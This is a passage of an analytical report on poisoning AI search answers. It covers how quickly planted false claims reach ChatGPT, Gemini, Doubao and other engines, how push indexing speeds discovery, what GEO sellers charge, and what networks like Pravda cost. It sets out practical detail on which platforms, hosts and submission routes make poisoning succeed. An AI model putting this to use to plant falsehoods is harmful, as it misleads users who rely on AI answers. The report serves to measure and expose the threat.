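Ray wondered whether her site had an advantage because many other sites link to it and it has a reputation in her field. A BBC journalist then tried a similar trick on his own little-visited site, and Google and ChatGPT also repeated his claim within 24 hours. This suggests that the one-day figure isn't peculiar to one well-known blog. But the two tests cover only two pages, both on existing personal sites and about subjects that nobody else had covered.

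A longer test had slower results. Makosiewicz (2025), who works for the SEO software company Ahrefs, invented a maker of luxury paperweights and built a website for it in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*. Over two months, he asked eight AI products 56 questions about the brand. Most of the questions assumed something false, such as one asking which celebrity had endorsed the paperweights.

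When he first asked, the site had been in Google's and Bing's indexes for a couple of weeks. ChatGPT made good use of it, but Gemini and Google's AI Mode often could not find it, even though both search through Google. Claude never used it during the test. This is the clearest example of the difference between indexing latency, which had ended, and citation latency, which continued on Gemini and AI Mode and may never have ended on Claude.

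Makosiewicz then planted three contradictory stories about the company on a new blog, Reddit and Medium. Answers from Gemini and AI Mode stopped expressing doubt and repeated the Reddit and Medium versions. Gemini and Perplexity included planted details in 37% to 39% of their answers, and the two ChatGPT models in less than 7%. He did not record when each product first used the new material, so the test does not measure the delay. The results suggest that a false claim on an established platform can appear in the answers of an engine that has failed to pick up a new website for weeks.

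Both authors have a commercial incentive to publish striking results, though that is no reason to doubt what they saw. Ray advises companies on search, and Makosiewicz's article recommends an Ahrefs product for tracking AI answers about a brand.

### Is "within a day" right?

Marketers often say that their work shows results in AI search almost immediately. PPC Land reports in *Semrush triples AI visibility in one month with systematic optimization* that Semrush, which sells SEO software, saw results from its own campaign "within days, sometimes hours". Semrush was promoting a well-known brand, so an unknown publisher can't expect the same speed.

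The results from Liu and colleagues, which cover three subjects on ten engines, allow a fairer test of the "within a day" claim. Of the 30 combinations, eight produced a citation on Day 1, six more did so later in the week, and 16 produced none. The claim was therefore right for 27% of all combinations and 40% of those involving the invented concept.

The typical delay depends entirely on how one treats the 16 failures. Among the 14 combinations that produced a citation, the median delay is one day. Among all 30 there is no median within the week, because fewer than half had produced a citation by Day 7. The relationship between the two is

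P(cited by day t) = P(cited within the week) × P(cited by day t | cited within the week)

For Day 1 this gives 14/30 × 8/14 = 8/30, or 27%. Someone who looks only at successes sees 8/14, or 57%, and may mistake it for the overall rate.

The 16 failures also may not be permanent. The data show only that the delay was longer than seven days, which statisticians call right censoring. Yuanbao, for example, did not cite the keyboard posts in the first week but cited them between Days 12 and 15, after Liu and colleagues had deleted them. Standard methods for censored data, such as the Kaplan–Meier estimator, keep each case in the denominator for as long as somebody is observing it, and estimate the share of cases that have been cited by each day without assuming that the rest never will be.

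A widely repeated marketing figure leaves out pages that were never cited. VaynerMedia's *90% of your brands content is cited in AI* promises this result "within just 37 days of publication". The figure comes from a company that measures AI citations for marketers. As Ephemeral Newsletter's *Clocking AI Citations* points out, the data covered only about 900 new marketing pages that ChatGPT or Claude had cited at least once. Ninety percent of those pages received their first citation within 37 days. Nobody outside the company knows how many other pages were never cited.

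That missing number could change the result. If the 900 pages came from 1,000 published ones, 81% of all published pages were cited within 37 days, but if they came from 3,000, only 27% were. The data also covered only 60 days, so pages that took longer to be cited were more likely to be left out. A page published on day 40, for example, could enter the sample only if an engine cited it within the next 20 days. Ephemeral Newsletter adds that a page may go uncited because nobody has asked a relevant question.

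Publication bias has the same effect on individual tests. Many more people read an article about an AI system that repeated a fake story within a day than an article about one that didn't. Suppose 100 people try the trick and 27 succeed within a day, the same rate as in the 30 combinations. If 18 of those 27 write about it and only 7 of the other 73 do, readers will see a success rate of 72%.

A few failed attempts have been published. *What Happens When You Launch a Website Without Google or Bing* (Yesilyurt, 2025) describes an attempt to get a new website into ChatGPT within 24 hours. Yesilyurt announced its pages only through IndexNow, a service for notifying search engines of new pages. After three days no search engine had indexed any of them, and he gave up. On the tenth day, he found that Google had indexed three pages and Bing one, and that ChatGPT listed three as sources. The delay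 was therefore between three and ten days, though the test would have counted as a complete failure if he had not checked again.

Google's AI search generally repeats a false claim within a day when the claim appears on an existing site or popular platform and the subject has no other coverage. Ray, the BBC journalist, and Liu and colleagues all found this. The evidence on ChatGPT conflicts. The false claim appeared in less than a day in the BBC test, but the Cactus Gravity Protocol took four days. The tests used different sites, subjects and months, and any of these could explain the difference.

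### How an empty subject shortens the delay

Once an index contains a page about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, almost any search for that name should find it. A new page about the future of junior programmers may enter the index just as quickly, but to appear in answers it must also outrank some of the articles published on that question over many years, and it may never do so.

The results from Liu and colleagues fit this account. Two of the three engines that cited the opinion posts did so on Day 1, as early as any engine cited the invented concept. The crowded subject made citation rarer, but there is no clear sign that it delayed the citations that did occur. Rarer citation still lengthens the median delay when engines that did not cite the posts are included. Across all ten engines, the median is between Days 3 and 4 for the invented concept and more than a week for the opinion subject.

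The keyboard result complicates this explanation. The keyboard was as fictitious as the protocol, and no engine had information about it beforehand, yet only three engines cited it. This may be because Liu and colleagues asked which keyboard would suit a given situation and whether to buy it, and many real keyboards compete with it in answers to such questions. A subject that nobody has written about can therefore still face competition from existing pages that answer the same questions. The researchers caution that their three subjects differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of competition.

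In a related result, Guerra and colleagues found that adding two phrases from the planted page to a neutral question raised the success rate from 29% to 39% for ChatGPT, from 32% to 39% for Gemini and from 32% to 38% for Sonar Pro.

The kind of void mattered more. Pages that attached an invented fact to a recent event appeared in 44 of 90 answers (49%), while pages that supported a loaded or conspiratorial question appeared in 19 of 99 (19%). The difference remained after the researchers accounted for which sites hosted the pages. They suggest that search engines favour recent material and that loaded questions may lead to more cautious answers, but they did not test either explanation.

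One of the event pages, about the heavily reported Epstein case, appeared in only one of nine answers. A single page is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with a false detail getting lost among many real reports.

The 49% was also measured on Day 25, when none of these events was still breaking news. If reporters fill a void quickly, Google's 48-hour indexing time could already be too slow for a false claim to appear first, and Guerra and colleagues asked no questions during those two days.

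## Can a publisher get a page indexed sooner?

A publisher can get a page indexed sooner by telling a search engine that the page is new or has changed, instead of waiting for its crawler. This practice, called push indexing, mainly speeds up discovery, the first step towards an answer. The engine may still not crawl the page, index it or return it in a search. But submission seems to matter a great deal for new sites. When Guerra and colleagues submitted pages on new sites to Google by hand, the pages appeared in 29% of answers, while similar pages that they left for search engines to find appeared in none.

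### Where the time goes

In October 2026, Gary Illyes, an analyst at Google, showed an audience in Barcelona the company's internal data on how long each step takes. *Google says new pages take about 20 hours to be found* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google typically discovers a new address in about 20 hours, but the slowest cases take weeks or are never discovered. *Google: How Long It Takes Google Search* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that indexing then takes about 1.5 hours, but can take months or never happen if Google doubts the page's quality. Google has not published these figures. They come from an attendee's notes, which leave out the fastest times.

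Discovery therefore accounts for about 20 of the typical 21.5 hours, though typical times for separate steps don't add up exactly. This suggests that an instant notice could save most of a day for an ordinary page, and far more for one that Google would otherwise take weeks to find or miss entirely. The 21.5-hour total also fits the tests in which a false claim reached Google's AI answers within 24 hours.

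Google's help page for site owners gives a slower estimate, saying that crawling can take a few days to a few weeks. This estimate covers both new and changed pages, but changed pages take longer. Illyes said Google typically revisits a known page after about 30 days. An attacker who adds a false comment to an old discussion thread, as Zhang and colleagues simulated, may therefore wait longer than one who publishes a new page, unless Google visits that thread often.

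### Asking Google

Google does not accept payment for crawling, indexing or ranking, according to its guide to how its search works. Google offers three free ways to submit pages, but only two are open to ordinary articles.

The first is a sitemap. According to Illyes, processing a sitemap takes about 24 hours but can take up to 14 days, and some sitemaps are never processed because of their poor quality. A sitemap is therefore usually no faster than ordinary discovery, and mainly helps with pages that the crawler would otherwise reach late or miss. It has no effect until the search engine finds it. All of Guerra and colleagues' sites had a sitemap, including those whose pages never appeared in an answer.

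Site owners can also enter a single address in Search Console and request indexing. Google limits the number of requests, accepts them only from people who manage the site, and warns that repeated requests don't speed up crawling. *It Can Take Google Time To Understand The Unique Value* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the owner of a new site whose requests all failed with an error, although Google had found the 644 addresses in the site's sitemap. Google's John Mueller offered to pass the problem on, but advised the owner to focus on normal crawling instead of the tool, and said Google's systems can take time to recognise what is valuable about a new site.

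Spam is one reason for Google's caution. In 2020, while the request tool was temporarily suspended, Mueller said it also attracted spammers (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google: No Plans On Taking Away Request Indexing Tool*, 2020).

The third route, Google's Indexing API, lets a site's software notify Google automatically. It accepts only pages with a job advertisement or a livestreamed video event, labelled as such in the page's code, according to *Using the Indexing API*, so an article about a false ranking update or an invented supplement does not qualify. Google also checks submissions for spam and can withdraw access from users who abuse the service, according to the *Indexing API Quickstart*.

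Even eligible sites have had trouble using Google's Indexing API. In September, Southern (2026) reported in *Job Boards Say Google Indexing API Requests Get No Response* that job site operators had complained that Google had not answered their approval requests for months. In October, Google removed the form for requesting a higher limit. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops the quota form from its 200-a-day Indexing API page*, found no remaining page that explained how to get approval or exceed the default limit of 200 requests a day.

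When Google accepts a notice through the API, its reply means only that it may try to crawl the page soon. The site can check when Google last received a notice, but the API doesn't report when Google indexed the page.

### IndexNow

IndexNow is an open protocol for notifying several search engines at once about new, changed or deleted pages. According to IndexNow's *Documentation*, a publisher must first prove control of the site by placing a text file on it that contains a key of 8 to 128 characters. The publisher then sends a web request with the key and up to 10,000 page addresses. The search engine fetches the file and checks that the keys match.

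Someone with an ordinary Medium or Reddit account normally can't use IndexNow for their posts, because they can't place a key file on the platform to prove control. Google's request tool has a similar restriction. An attacker can therefore use these tools only for a site they run, but posts on platforms have done better in tests so far. Liu and colleagues' platform posts reached some engines within a day, while their self-hosted posts failed.

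An engine that receives a notice must share it with the other participants. It signs each notice it shares so that they can verify the sender, and IndexNow's *Documentation for search engines* requires it to check the list of participants at least once every 24 hours. In September 2026, IndexNow's *FAQ* listed Amazon, Microsoft's Bing, Naver in South Korea, Seznam in the Czech Republic, Yandex in Russia and Yep. According to Search Engine Roundtable, only Bing and Yandex took part at launch, and Google was invited but did not join. Google had still not joined in 2026, according to *IndexNow* on specification.website, a guide to web standards.

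None of the companies behind the ten answer engines that Liu and colleagues tested is on the list. IndexNow could still help a page reach one of those engines if the engine gets search results from a participant, but operators often don't disclose their suppliers. Guerra and colleagues found some overlap between ChatGPT's search logs and Google's results for the same queries, but they could not tell whether ChatGPT used its own index, an outside supplier or both. Amazon's participation might help a page reach AI systems that search Amazon's web index through AWS, if the notices feed that index.

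A successful reply from IndexNow confirms only that the search engine has received the address. Whether each engine then crawls the page depends on its schedule, its assessment of the page's quality and its crawl limit for the site, which submitted pages count towards. One engine may index a page that another doesn't. In the earlier formula for the chain from publication to answer, submitting a page can raise P(indexed by t), but it doesn't directly change P(retrieved | indexed) or P(used | retrieved).

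IndexNow's FAQ says that ordinary crawling can take days or even weeks and that notices usually speed it up. Its publishers have an interest in promoting the protocol, and the FAQ gives no measurement of the time saved. Yesilyurt ran an independent test that relied on IndexNow alone. By the tenth day, Google had indexed more of his pages than Bing, even though Bing receives the notices and Google doesn't, so Google must have found those pages some other way. This result is not encouraging, but a single small website can't settle whether notices speed up indexing.

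A better test would be to publish many similar pages on one site, send notices for a randomly chosen half, and check every day which pages each engine had indexed. The difference in indexing delay between the halves would show how much time the notices saved.

Faster indexing also gives an attacker little advantage over honest publishers. WordPress, Shopify and Wix all support IndexNow directly or through add-ons, so a news site can announce its report as quickly as an attacker can announce a false one. The advantage is greater on an invented subject, where no honest publisher is competing.

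### Old sites, submitted sites and sites left alone

Guerra and colleagues' results differed sharply between their three kinds of host. The old domain, which held 20 pages, already had links from other sites, several indexed pages and a connection to Search Console. The new sites, on the web hosting service GitHub Pages, held 21 pages that the researchers submitted by hand and 15 that they did not. The table shows how many Day 25 answers used the planted content or linked to the page. Each model gave three answers per page.

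| Host | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old domain | 47 of 60 (78%) | 23 of 60 (38%) | 31 of 60 (52%) | 101 of 180 (56%) |
| New site, submitted | 9 of 63 (14%) | 27 of 63 (43%) | 19 of 63 (30%) | 55 of 189 (29%) |
| New site, not submitted | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 135 |

The two groups of new sites give the best evidence on submission because they used the same kind of host. The 135 failures involve only 15 pages, so counting pages is safer than counting answers. At least 15 of the 21 submitted pages appeared in an answer, compared with none of the 15 unsubmitted ones. If submission made no difference and the researchers had assigned topics at random, the chance of a result this lopsided would be about 1 in 100,000.

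However, this comparison doesn't measure the time saved. Google indexed the submitted pages within 48 hours, but when, or whether, it indexed the others is unknown. Some of the unsubmitted pages might have appeared in answers after Day 25.

Submitting the pages to Google also seems to have helped with engines that Google doesn't run. The researchers describe submitting them only to Google, yet ChatGPT used or linked to them in 43% of its answers. ChatGPT and Perplexity may get some results or page addresses from Google, directly or through a supplier. Their crawlers may also have found the pages independently, but the researchers couldn't check this because they had no access to GitHub's visitor logs.

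### Why the old domain helped Gemini most

The old domain's advantage over submitted new sites was 64 percentage points for Gemini and 22 for Sonar Pro, while the new sites did slightly better on ChatGPT. Without Gemini, the overall gap shrinks from 27 points to about 8, with success rates of 45% for the old domain and 37% for the new sites.

Indexing delay can't explain Gemini's result, because Gemini searches through Google, which had indexed both groups of pages more than three weeks before Day 25. The difference must have arisen later, either in which pages Google's search returned or in which of those Gemini used. Google may have ranked pages on the established site higher, which would fit Mueller's remark about new sites. Submission got the other pages indexed, but they rarely appeared in Gemini's answers.

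ChatGPT's 4.5-point difference in favor of the new sites is probably not meaningful. With groups of this size, the margin of error would be about 17 points even if all the answers were independent, and the real margin is wider because answers about the same page tend to agree. The result does suggest that an old domain helps an attacker much less with ChatGPT than with Gemini.

Guerra and colleagues also estimated that the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) were about five times as high for the old domain as for a submitted new site, after accounting for the type of data void, the subject area, the AI model and the tone of the question. They assumed in their statistical model that the host had the same effect on all three AI models, so the fivefold figure averages a very large advantage on Gemini with little or none on ChatGPT.

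Each of the 56 pages had its own subject and went on only one kind of host, so the groups also covered different topics. On the old domain, a page about green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi appeared in all nine of its answers, while one about governments using 5G towers to move people to the countryside appeared in none. Results for the submitted new pages varied almost as much, from eight of nine answers for a page about making policy with emojis to none for one about an archaic name for tuberculosis in workplace rules. Differences between individual data voids accounted for about 37% of the variation that remained after the statistical adjustments.

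Researchers could address this problem by writing many comparable pages and assigning them to hosts at random. Publishing the same page on all three kinds of host would not have solved it, because search engines may treat the copies as duplicates.

Even random assignment would not show which feature of the old domain helped. Besides being old, the domain had links, indexed pages and a connection to Search Console, and Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these effects. An attacker who bought an equally old domain with few links and no indexed pages might do much worse than 56%.

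## What does it cost to plant one claim?

The lowest documented price for planting a claim is $14. Liu and colleagues paid that to a GEO seller, and 88 minutes later Doubao repeated their invented facts in an answer. The full cost also includes the labour of making up the claim, which the researchers had already done, and access to accounts that can post, which the seller already had. Failed attempts add to it too, and nobody knows how many similar purchases fail.

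### The $14 purchase

For this test, Liu and colleagues invented a research technique called "PedoSAT photoacoustic cryo-microtomography", with made-up abbreviations and results, including a resolution of 0.37 micrometres. They first checked that ten answer engines and three web search engines returned nothing about it. They then posed as researchers who wanted more attention for a recent publication and contacted a seller that advertised publicly. The seller's prices included $70 for a self-service package and $140 a year for a managed one. Liu and colleagues chose the cheapest option, which cost $14 and covered Chinese websites.

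The researchers paid at 18:16. By 18:44 the seller had published 13 posts, at about $1.08 each: five on Sohu, four on the news site Toutiao, two on Yidianzixun, and one each on Zhihu and CSDN. The researchers opened all 13 pages instead of relying on the seller's report. At 19:44 Doubao cited one of the Sohu posts in an answer that contained their markers.

Much of the $14 probably paid for access to accounts. The seller used existing accounts whose earlier posts covered unrelated commercial subjects. Toutiao accepts articles only from accounts with at least 1,000 followers and an average of 50 reads per article over the past 30 days, so someone with a new account could not have placed four articles there in 28 minutes. The writing must have taken very little work, since the seller published a post about every two minutes.

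This purchase is a single case, so it can't establish how often the service succeeds. With one success in one attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The conditions were also favourable, because no other page mentioned PedoSAT and four of the five sites were ones that answer engines often cite. The researchers report one answer from one engine, and they don't say how many other answers left the claim out.

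### What GEO sellers charge

Liu and colleagues also searched for GEO companies between January 2025 and March 2026 and found 13. Eight served the Chinese market and five the English-language market. Eight of the 13 published an entry price. These prices ranged from $280 to $30,000 a year (the highest was listed as $2,500 a month), with a median of about $2,000 a year.

The prices cover different services. Six of the Chinese companies in the researchers' list offer to post material across several websites, although the text of the paper gives the number as three. None of the English-market companies offers this. They sell help with writing content and software that tracks a brand's appearances in AI answers. The $2,500 price is from one of these companies, so it is weak evidence of what planting a claim costs.

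All of this comes from advertising, and Liu and colleagues did not verify that any of the 13 services worked. The survey probably missed the cheapest sellers, because the vendor that sold the researchers the PedoSAT posts priced its managed service at half the lowest annual price on the list.

Chinese journalists have reported prices on a similar scale. 宋 and 王 (2026) based *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么？*, their report for the newspaper National Business Daily, on interviews with nine GEO companies. They say a seller may charge about 2,000 yuan to get a brand into AI answers, and that less scrupulous sellers fill small websites and personal accounts with poor or false articles, which cost from just over ten yuan to several tens of yuan each. The $1.08 posts were slightly cheaper than that, so the price Liu and colleagues paid doesn't look unusually low.

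Influencing answers about a real company costs far more. According to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026), listed companies and their public relations firms meet GEO sellers before earnings announcements to plan the answers investors will get from chatbots. The service costs about 50,000 yuan a quarter, or 20,000 to 30,000 yuan when bought by the month.

| What the buyer gets | Price | In dollars, at about 7 yuan to the dollar | Reported by |
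|---|---|---|---|
| One post, as part of a batch of 13 | $1.08 | $1.08 | Liu and colleagues |
| One low-grade article | Ten-odd to several tens of yuan | Roughly $2 to $10 | 宋 and 王 |
| A brand placed in AI answers | About 2,000 yuan | $290 | 宋 and 王 |
| Answers about a company's earnings, for a quarter | About 50,000 yuan | $7,100 | Caixin Global |

The sellers in the Caixin article guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI system about the earnings will see the client's version. Nobody has tested this, and it would be hard to check. In *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 古 (2026) points out that answers vary with the model, the wording and the user's account. A seller's screenshot may therefore show one unusually favorable answer. China now has voluntary standards for the trade that cover contracts, pricing and manipulation, according to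 Pentzek (2026), in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*.

On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV used its annual consumer-rights programme to show GEO sellers spreading false information in bulk to influence AI answers, as Lv reported the next day in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) confirms that the programme made up a product for the purpose. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), an industry insider working at CCTV's request used software sold openly on a Chinese shopping site to create a fake smartwatch and publish invented reviews of it within hours. A popular chatbot soon recommended the watch. Caixin Global reported that the software wrote more than ten articles and that two AI models ranked the product highly within days.

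These accounts don't include the price of the software, so the programme is better evidence about labour than about money. One person with a purchased tool could do in hours work that would once have required several writers. The programme was also a staged demonstration with an invented product, and a broadcaster has little reason to air a demonstration that fails.

### Getting an account that can post

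Someone who doesn't pay a seller needs their own accounts. In April 2026 Liu and colleagues tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publication platforms that answer engines cite, and to publish up to 20 harmless posts from every account that worked. They rated the difficulty of opening an account and of posting from it as low, medium or high.

Fifteen of the 22 platforms had low or medium barriers to both. On 18 of the 22, review took minutes or caused no visible delay. Opening an account usually required only an email address or a phone number, so it took some time but almost no money.

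The remaining platforms were harder to use. Reddit, which the engines cited 572 times in the researchers' March survey, requires new users to earn points from other members before they can post freely, and its communities delete many posts. Yahoo publishes only material from partner media companies. NetEase took a week to approve an account. Sohu asks for proof of identity, which would discourage anyone who wants to stay anonymous, but the researchers posted there without trouble.

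An attacker can often avoid the difficult sites. On average, 8.2 of each engine's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish. This figure counts sites, so it doesn't mean that ordinary users wrote 82% of the cited pages.

Most of the work on an account comes before the first post, which gives sellers an advantage over individuals. In a hypothetical case, building an account takes $200 worth of work, and the account can publish 1,000 posts before the platform closes it. The account then adds 20 cents to the cost of each post, but someone who wants to publish only one post would bear the full $200. This shows how a seller could profitably charge $1.08 for a post that would cost an individual much more.

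### The $1,080 study

Guerra and colleagues spent $1,080 on their whole study of 56 pages. That is about $19 per page, or $33 for each of the 33 pages that appeared in at least one answer, but neither figure is a reasonable estimate of what an attack costs.

The researchers don't break down the total, but their work included much that an attacker could skip, such as questioning three AI models every day, since the intended victims ask the questions in a real attack. Before building the pages, the researchers also used ChatGPT to label thousands of existing web pages for 15 writing features, to learn which ones made citation more likely.

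In other ways, $1,080 is too low. It apparently leaves out the researchers' time. Two of them wrote 90 ideas for false claims. The others checked these, and the whole group then discussed them in three one-hour meetings and dropped 34. Two researchers also checked every finished page by hand. An attacker could skip the ethical review that accounted for some of this work, but would still need to find a data void.

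Hosting costs are also unclear. GitHub Pages, which hosted the new sites, is free for public projects. The researchers don't say whether they bought the old domain for the study or already had it. Guerra and colleagues note that established domains are scarcer and more expensive than new ones but don't give a price. Since the old domain produced the best results, its price is probably the most important missing number.

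### Attempts that fail

In a test with obscure travel destinations, Liu and colleagues published 40 posts on their own WordPress site, and no engine cited any of them within a week. At $1.08 each, those posts would have cost $43, so even cheap posts can be poor value if they are in the wrong place.

Paying a professional doesn't guarantee success either. 古 describes a moving company that paid a seller several thousand yuan for high rankings on several AI platforms. The seller told the company to register multiple accounts and keep publishing articles, so the client did much of the work itself. After almost a month, the company had gained no visibility, and it struggled to get a refund. The failed campaign cost dozens of times as much as the PedoSAT purchase, not counting the month of work.

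A seller can also harm its own client. In another case from 古, a logistics company founded in 2024 discovered that the seller it had paid for publicity had published articles celebrating the company's tenth anniversary and describing a factory it didn't have. The company would then have to correct these false statements.

Attackers also risk legal penalties, which price lists leave out. 陈 and 朱 (2026), who study competition law at Nankai University, argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that China's advertising and competition laws already cover invented rankings, ratings and expert reviews. They say that a client who orders such fabrications, or knowingly allows them, should usually bear the main responsibility, though sellers can also be liable. Authorities do not necessarily have to prove that an AI system cited the material or that anyone believed it, so a failed attempt can still lead to a penalty.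 If each attempt carried a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine (both numbers are invented), the expected penalty would be $100, or about seven times the price of the 13 posts.

### Expected cost per successful claim

These costs can be combined in one formula:

expected cost per successful claim = cost per attempt ÷ probability of success

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. A $14 attempt that works half the time therefore costs an average of $28 per success. The cost per attempt should include money spent, labour, a share of the accounts' cost and any expected penalty.

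The cost depends on how success is defined. Here, an attack succeeds if an engine picked at random from the ten that Liu and colleagues tested repeats a marker from the posts at least once in a week of daily questions. Six of the ten engines did so for the Cactus Gravity Protocol, the empty subject, and two did so for the debate about junior programmers, the contested subject.

| | Empty subject | Contested subject |
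|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 6 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
| Expected cost at $14 per attempt | $23 | $70 |
| Expected cost with an hour's work at $20 added | $57 | $170 |

The calculation assumes that labour costs $20, that the seller's 13 posts would work as well as the nine that the researchers themselves posted about each subject, and that the seller would charge the same for both subjects. It leaves out penalties.

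The estimates are very rough because they are based on only ten engines. At $14 per attempt, the 95% confidence interval runs from $17 to $45 for the empty subject and from $27 to about $250 for the contested one, so the two ranges overlap. The $14 option covered only Chinese websites. Three of the six Chinese engines repeated a marker for the empty subject and two did for the contested one, so counting only those engines would change the estimates to $28 and $42.

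Attempts are probably not independent. If an engine does not cite one batch of posts because it rarely cites the sites they are on, it probably will not cite the next batch either. The average therefore describes neither DeepSeek nor Doubao well. An attacker could spend $14 repeatedly without reaching users of DeepSeek, which never cited any of the posts, but might need only one purchase to reach users of Doubao if the subject is invented.

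A single repetition in a week is also a low standard for success, and it understates the cost of planting claims about contested subjects. From each engine's first citation onward, 66 answers about the invented concept contained a marker, compared with three about the programmers. The same effort therefore produced 22 times as many answers with a marker for the invented concept, although the table shows only a threefold difference in cost.

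Even the programmer debate was a fairly easy target, because people already disagree about it and the researchers did not try to replace a well-established fact. Guerra and colleagues also excluded topics with plenty of reliable material. They explain that a fair comparison would have to keep the topic as constant as possible, and that planting falsehoods about something like vaccines raises further ethical problems.

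The market price is therefore the best available hint of what harder subjects cost. At $7,100 a quarter, the service for listed companies costs about 500 times as much as the PedoSAT purchase. Part of the difference pays for three months of work and the seller's profit. But official filings, news reports and analysts' comments also cover a company's earnings, and a seller has to compete with them.

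## What does it cost to keep many domains running, and what do they add?

Registering and hosting 150 websites for two years might cost about $16,500, which a company or government could easily afford. It is much less clear whether the extra sites get a false claim into more answers. Liu and colleagues had more success with one post on a popular platform than with 40 on a site of their own. Researchers also disagree about how far the best-known network of propaganda sites has influenced chatbots.

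### The Pravda network

That network is called Pravda, Russian for "truth". NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, drew attention to it in March 2025. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes an operation that publishes false claims to change what AI models answer, rather than to persuade human readers.

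The network had about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that about 40 of the sites are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. The network copies material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials rather than writing its own articles.

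Few people seem to read the Pravda network's sites. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of them. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means filling the web with material in the hope that language models will absorb it.

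### What the domains cost

The operators haven't published a budget, but a simple model gives the scale. Suppose a network has N domains. Buying and setting up each one costs s, and keeping it registered and online costs u a year. Each year the network loses domains at a rate r, for example because a host closes them or a government seizes them, and it replaces each one at the set-up price. Over T years, the total cost is

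C = N[s + (u + rs)T]

Suppose an attacker runs 150 domains for two years, and each domain costs $30 to set up and $25 a year to maintain. If half the domains are lost each year and replaced, replacements add an average of $15 per domain per year. Each domain then costs 30 + (25 + 15) × 2 = $110, and the whole network costs $16,500. The prices and the loss rate are invented, and real registration fees depend on the domain's ending. The total would be lower if some of the sites were subdomains, such as fr.example.com, which the owner of example.com can add for almost nothing.

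| Average life of a domain | Yearly loss rate | Cost of 150 domains for two years |
|---|---|---|
| No losses | 0 | $12,000 |
| Two years | 0.5 | $16,500 |
| Six months | 2 | $30,000 |
| One month | 12 | $120,000 |

Losing domains adds little to the budget unless they are lost quickly. Even if the average domain lasted only six months, the network would cost less than twice as much as in the original example. But each loss also sets the attacker back in a way the budget doesn't include, because a replacement domain starts with no links and isn't indexed. When Guerra and colleagues left new sites for search engines to discover, none of the pages on them appeared in an answer.

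### Articles and labour

The formula leaves out the cost of articles and staff. Pravda averaged about 9,800 articles a day in 2024, or 66 per site. If staff paid $20 an hour spent one minute on each, a year's articles would take 60,000 hours and cost $1.2 million. At the $1.08 a post that Liu and colleagues paid their GEO seller, the same articles would cost $3.9 million.

Software that copies and translates existing articles makes this volume affordable. The budget below assumes that the software costs a tenth of a cent per article and that one technician can run everything.

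| Item | Assumption | Cost over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 150 domains | As above | $16,500 |
| 3.6 million copied articles a year | 0.1 cent each | $7,200 |
| One technician | $40,000 a year | $80,000 |
| Total | | $103,700 |

Domains make up 16% of this budget, so the number of sites is a poor guide to how well funded a network is. The average cost per domain is about $690, but once the technician and the software are in place, another domain costs only $110 plus the cost of any new articles it carries. An operator can therefore keep adding sites even if each one achieves very little.

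### Twenty times the posts, five times the citations

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of publishing more posts, though on one platform rather than across many domains. They invented six pieces of futuristic equipment, including a battery backpack for an exoskeleton and a chip that connects to the brain. They posted about each one on Sohu, using the same template but varying the number of posts. They then asked all ten answer engines five questions about each invention and counted the links to their posts.

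| Posts about the invention | Links in answers | Links per post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 61 | 30.5 |
| 5 | 65 | 13 |
| 10 | 80 | 8 |
| 15 | 98 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 128 | 6.4 |

There were 5.3 times as many links with 20 posts as with one. Much of that increase came between one post and two. From two posts to 20, the number of links only slightly more than doubled.

Each row of the table also covers a different invention, which the researchers wrote about at a different time. One extra post coincided with 37 more links, and the next three with only four more, which looks more like a difference between the inventions than an effect of posting volume. Liu and colleagues treat the overall increase as an association. In a cleaner test, researchers would randomly assign several inventions to each posting volume and write about them all at the same time.

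More links don't necessarily mean that more people see the claim, because one answer can link to several posts. If the researchers asked each engine each question once, there were 50 answers per invention. An answer can link to a given post only once, so the lone post about the backpack appeared in 24 of the 50. ChatGPT and Qwen never cited any of the posts, and Google's AI search cited only the inventions with the fewest posts. At most 35 answers, from the other seven engines, could therefore have cited any of the 20 posts about the chip. The number of answers citing a post grew by less than half, from 24 to at most 35, so the rest of the increase in links must have come from extra links in the same answers.

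Several links might still make a claim look better supported to both the model and the reader. This experiment counted only links, so it doesn't show whether the answers repeated the invented facts more often.

The engines also responded differently to volume. Grok's links rose with each increase in posts, while Doubao's and Wenxin's peaked at 15 posts and then fell slightly. Even all 20 posts would not have reached ChatGPT's users.

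### One post in the right place

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the content similar and changed where they published it. They wrote two articles about each of five real but little-visited travel destinations, with the same structure and length but conflicting details. For some polar ruins, one article described an affordable day tour and the other an expensive private snowmobile. They published one article from each pair on a platform that answer engines often cite and the other on a platform that engines rarely or never cite.

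The article on the often-cited platform appeared in answers first for all five destinations. If placement made no difference, this would happen about 3% of the time. The researchers then added posts on the less-cited platforms to see how many it took to get one citation or marker into an answer. The best of these platforms, which had received three of the 17,211 citations in their March survey, needed 20 posts. The worst was the researchers' own WordPress site, where 40 posts produced no citation or marker within a week.

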